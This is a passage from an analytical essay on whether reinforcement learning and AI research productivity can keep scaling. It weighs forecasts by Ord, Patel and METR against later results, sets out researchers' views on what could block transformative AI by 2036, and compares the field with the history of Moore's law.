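| DeepSeek-R1, January 2025 | about 5% | 1.4 times |
| Beam, October 2026 | more than 1.7 times | at least 6.7 times |
| Inkling 2 Small, November 2026 | about 4 times | 8.2 times |

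The first column compares GPU-hours, which overstate RL's share of the computation because chips are less busy while they generate rollouts. The figure for Inkling is also partly an estimate. Still, Ord was right about the cost. For the two newer models, a tenfold increase in RL would multiply the total cost by roughly seven or eight. If he meant that companies would then find RL impractical, he has been wrong so far, because they have kept paying for it. Whether they pay for the next tenfold increase depends as much on their revenue as on how well the models learn.

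Patel's December 2025 doubts about generalisation and learning on the job are harder to score because they had no deadline. A year later, companies were still training on huge numbers of separate tasks, as he would have expected, and METR's results on judgement are consistent with weak transfer to work that is hard to grade. But solving a famous open problem in topology takes more than repeating a practised skill. The evidence still supports his doubts about learning on the job and is mixed on generalisation.

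Even a specialist with access to the data underestimated the short-run trend. A METR researcher forecast the longest time horizon any AI model would have at the end of 2026, giving a median of 24 hours and an 80th percentile of 40. *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* reports that Opus 4.6 had reached half the median by February. If the horizon doubled every four months from there, it would reach almost 70 hours by December, well above the 80th percentile.

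These forecasters knew the field well, and those who gave numbers for task length underestimated how fast it would grow. That is a reason to doubt confident predictions that RL is about to stall. It is only weak evidence about 2040, because all the forecasts covered three years or less and companies increased their compute throughout.

### What could prevent transformative AI by 2036

In *AI researchers debate how close we are to recursive self-improvement* (September 2026), Patel asked three researchers to suppose that superintelligent AI had not transformed the world by 2036 and to name the most likely technical reason, leaving aside wars and bans. He asked them to explain that outcome, so their answers don't show how likely they think it is.

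Millidge, chief technology officer of the open-model developer Zyphra, described a scenario in which models become extremely good at everything people put into a benchmark or an environment, but a gap between simulation and reality persists, general learning ability never emerges, and nobody solves learning on the job. The scenario is close to the expert-systems worry he had raised a year earlier, but he now considers it unlikely because he already sees RL generalise in practice. His change of emphasis deserves some weight because he had been one of the loop's better-known critics.

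John Schulman, a co-founder of OpenAI and now chief scientist at Thinking Machines, agreed and described a cycle he has watched repeat. A new model amazes people, but after about a month of use it starts to feel dumb. Each model catches up with people in some areas, and then its remaining weaknesses, such as poor judgement or an inability to check its own work, limit what it can do. He finds it hard to predict how many more times this will happen.

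Schulman also said that a model can write far more code than a person without making a researcher 100 times as productive. If coding takes half of a researcher's time and AI makes it 100 times faster, the whole job gets only about twice as fast. To go further, AI has to take over the other half, which includes the judgement that METR's tests found lacking. Schulman's cycle is compatible with decades of steady gains from the loop, one weakness at a time, and mainly contradicts forecasts of an explosion.

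A wider sample of researchers was more sceptical. In a survey for the AI society AAAI's *2025 Presidential Panel on the Future of AI Research*, 76 percent of 475 respondents thought it "unlikely" or "very unlikely" that "scaling up current AI approaches" would yield artificial general intelligence. AAAI published the survey in March 2025, only months after the first reasoning models. The question was also about general intelligence rather than continued progress, so someone could expect the training loop to deliver useful gains for thirty years and still give the sceptical answer.

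The respondents may have expected a new approach to sustain progress. Greenblatt counts perhaps two trend-breaking breakthroughs in the past 20 years, the rise of deep learning and large-scale generative pretraining. If such breakthroughs arrive at random about once a decade, the chance of at least one in the next 20 years is 86 percent. At one every 20 years, the slowest rate he considers reasonable, the chance is 63 percent. The current loop may therefore never have to sustain AI progress for decades by itself.

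### Fifty years of better chips

Charlie O'Neill, head of model training at Baseten and the third researcher in Patel's discussion, asked how far the current recipe of Transformers and RL is from the best learner that could run on a chip. He could imagine the field just continuing to scale that recipe and its environments, which he compared to Moore's law, the regular doubling of the number of transistors on a chip. Many people instead assume that once AI is even slightly better than every human at AI research, running hundreds of thousands of copies will overcome any bottleneck.

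Moore's law has a long enough record to test a claim about decades of progress. In *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?* (2020), Bloom, Jones, Van Reenen and Webb measured the research effort needed to sustain it. From the early 1970s to 2014, chip density grew by about 35 percent a year, doubling roughly every two years. To measure research effort, they divided the industry's research spending by the wages of skilled workers. Each doubling took more than 18 times as many researchers in 2014 as in the early 1970s. Research productivity, the growth rate divided by research effort, fell by about 7 percent a year.

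The history of chipmaking supports the long-run claim in one respect. Each method of making chips eventually reached its limits, but engineers kept finding new ones, so overall progress was steady. A training loop that moves from one set of tasks to the next could sustain AI progress in the same way. Ideas for improving chips became 18 times harder to find, but progress continued because the industry's sales grew enough to pay for the extra research.

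AI has improved much faster than chips did, but its use of inputs has also grown at a rate that no industry can sustain for long. Chip research had to double about every ten years, which a growing industry could afford. At that pace, twenty more years would require less than four times as much effort. AI companies have been multiplying their compute every year. If horizons doubled at a constant rate while compute grew 2.5-fold a year, research productivity would fall by 60 percent a year, using the same formula with compute in place of researchers.

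The comparison could mislead in either direction. Chip engineers always aimed to fit more transistors in the same area, but AI companies keep replacing their benchmarks, which makes a constant rate of progress harder to define. AI research might also keep progressing without more people. Chip companies automated much of their design work and still needed 18 times the effort, but their software couldn't propose the next manufacturing process. If AI systems can supply the growing research effort themselves, the limit becomes the compute needed to run them and their experiments. AI companies will have to hire more researchers, as the chip industry did, if these systems can only write code.
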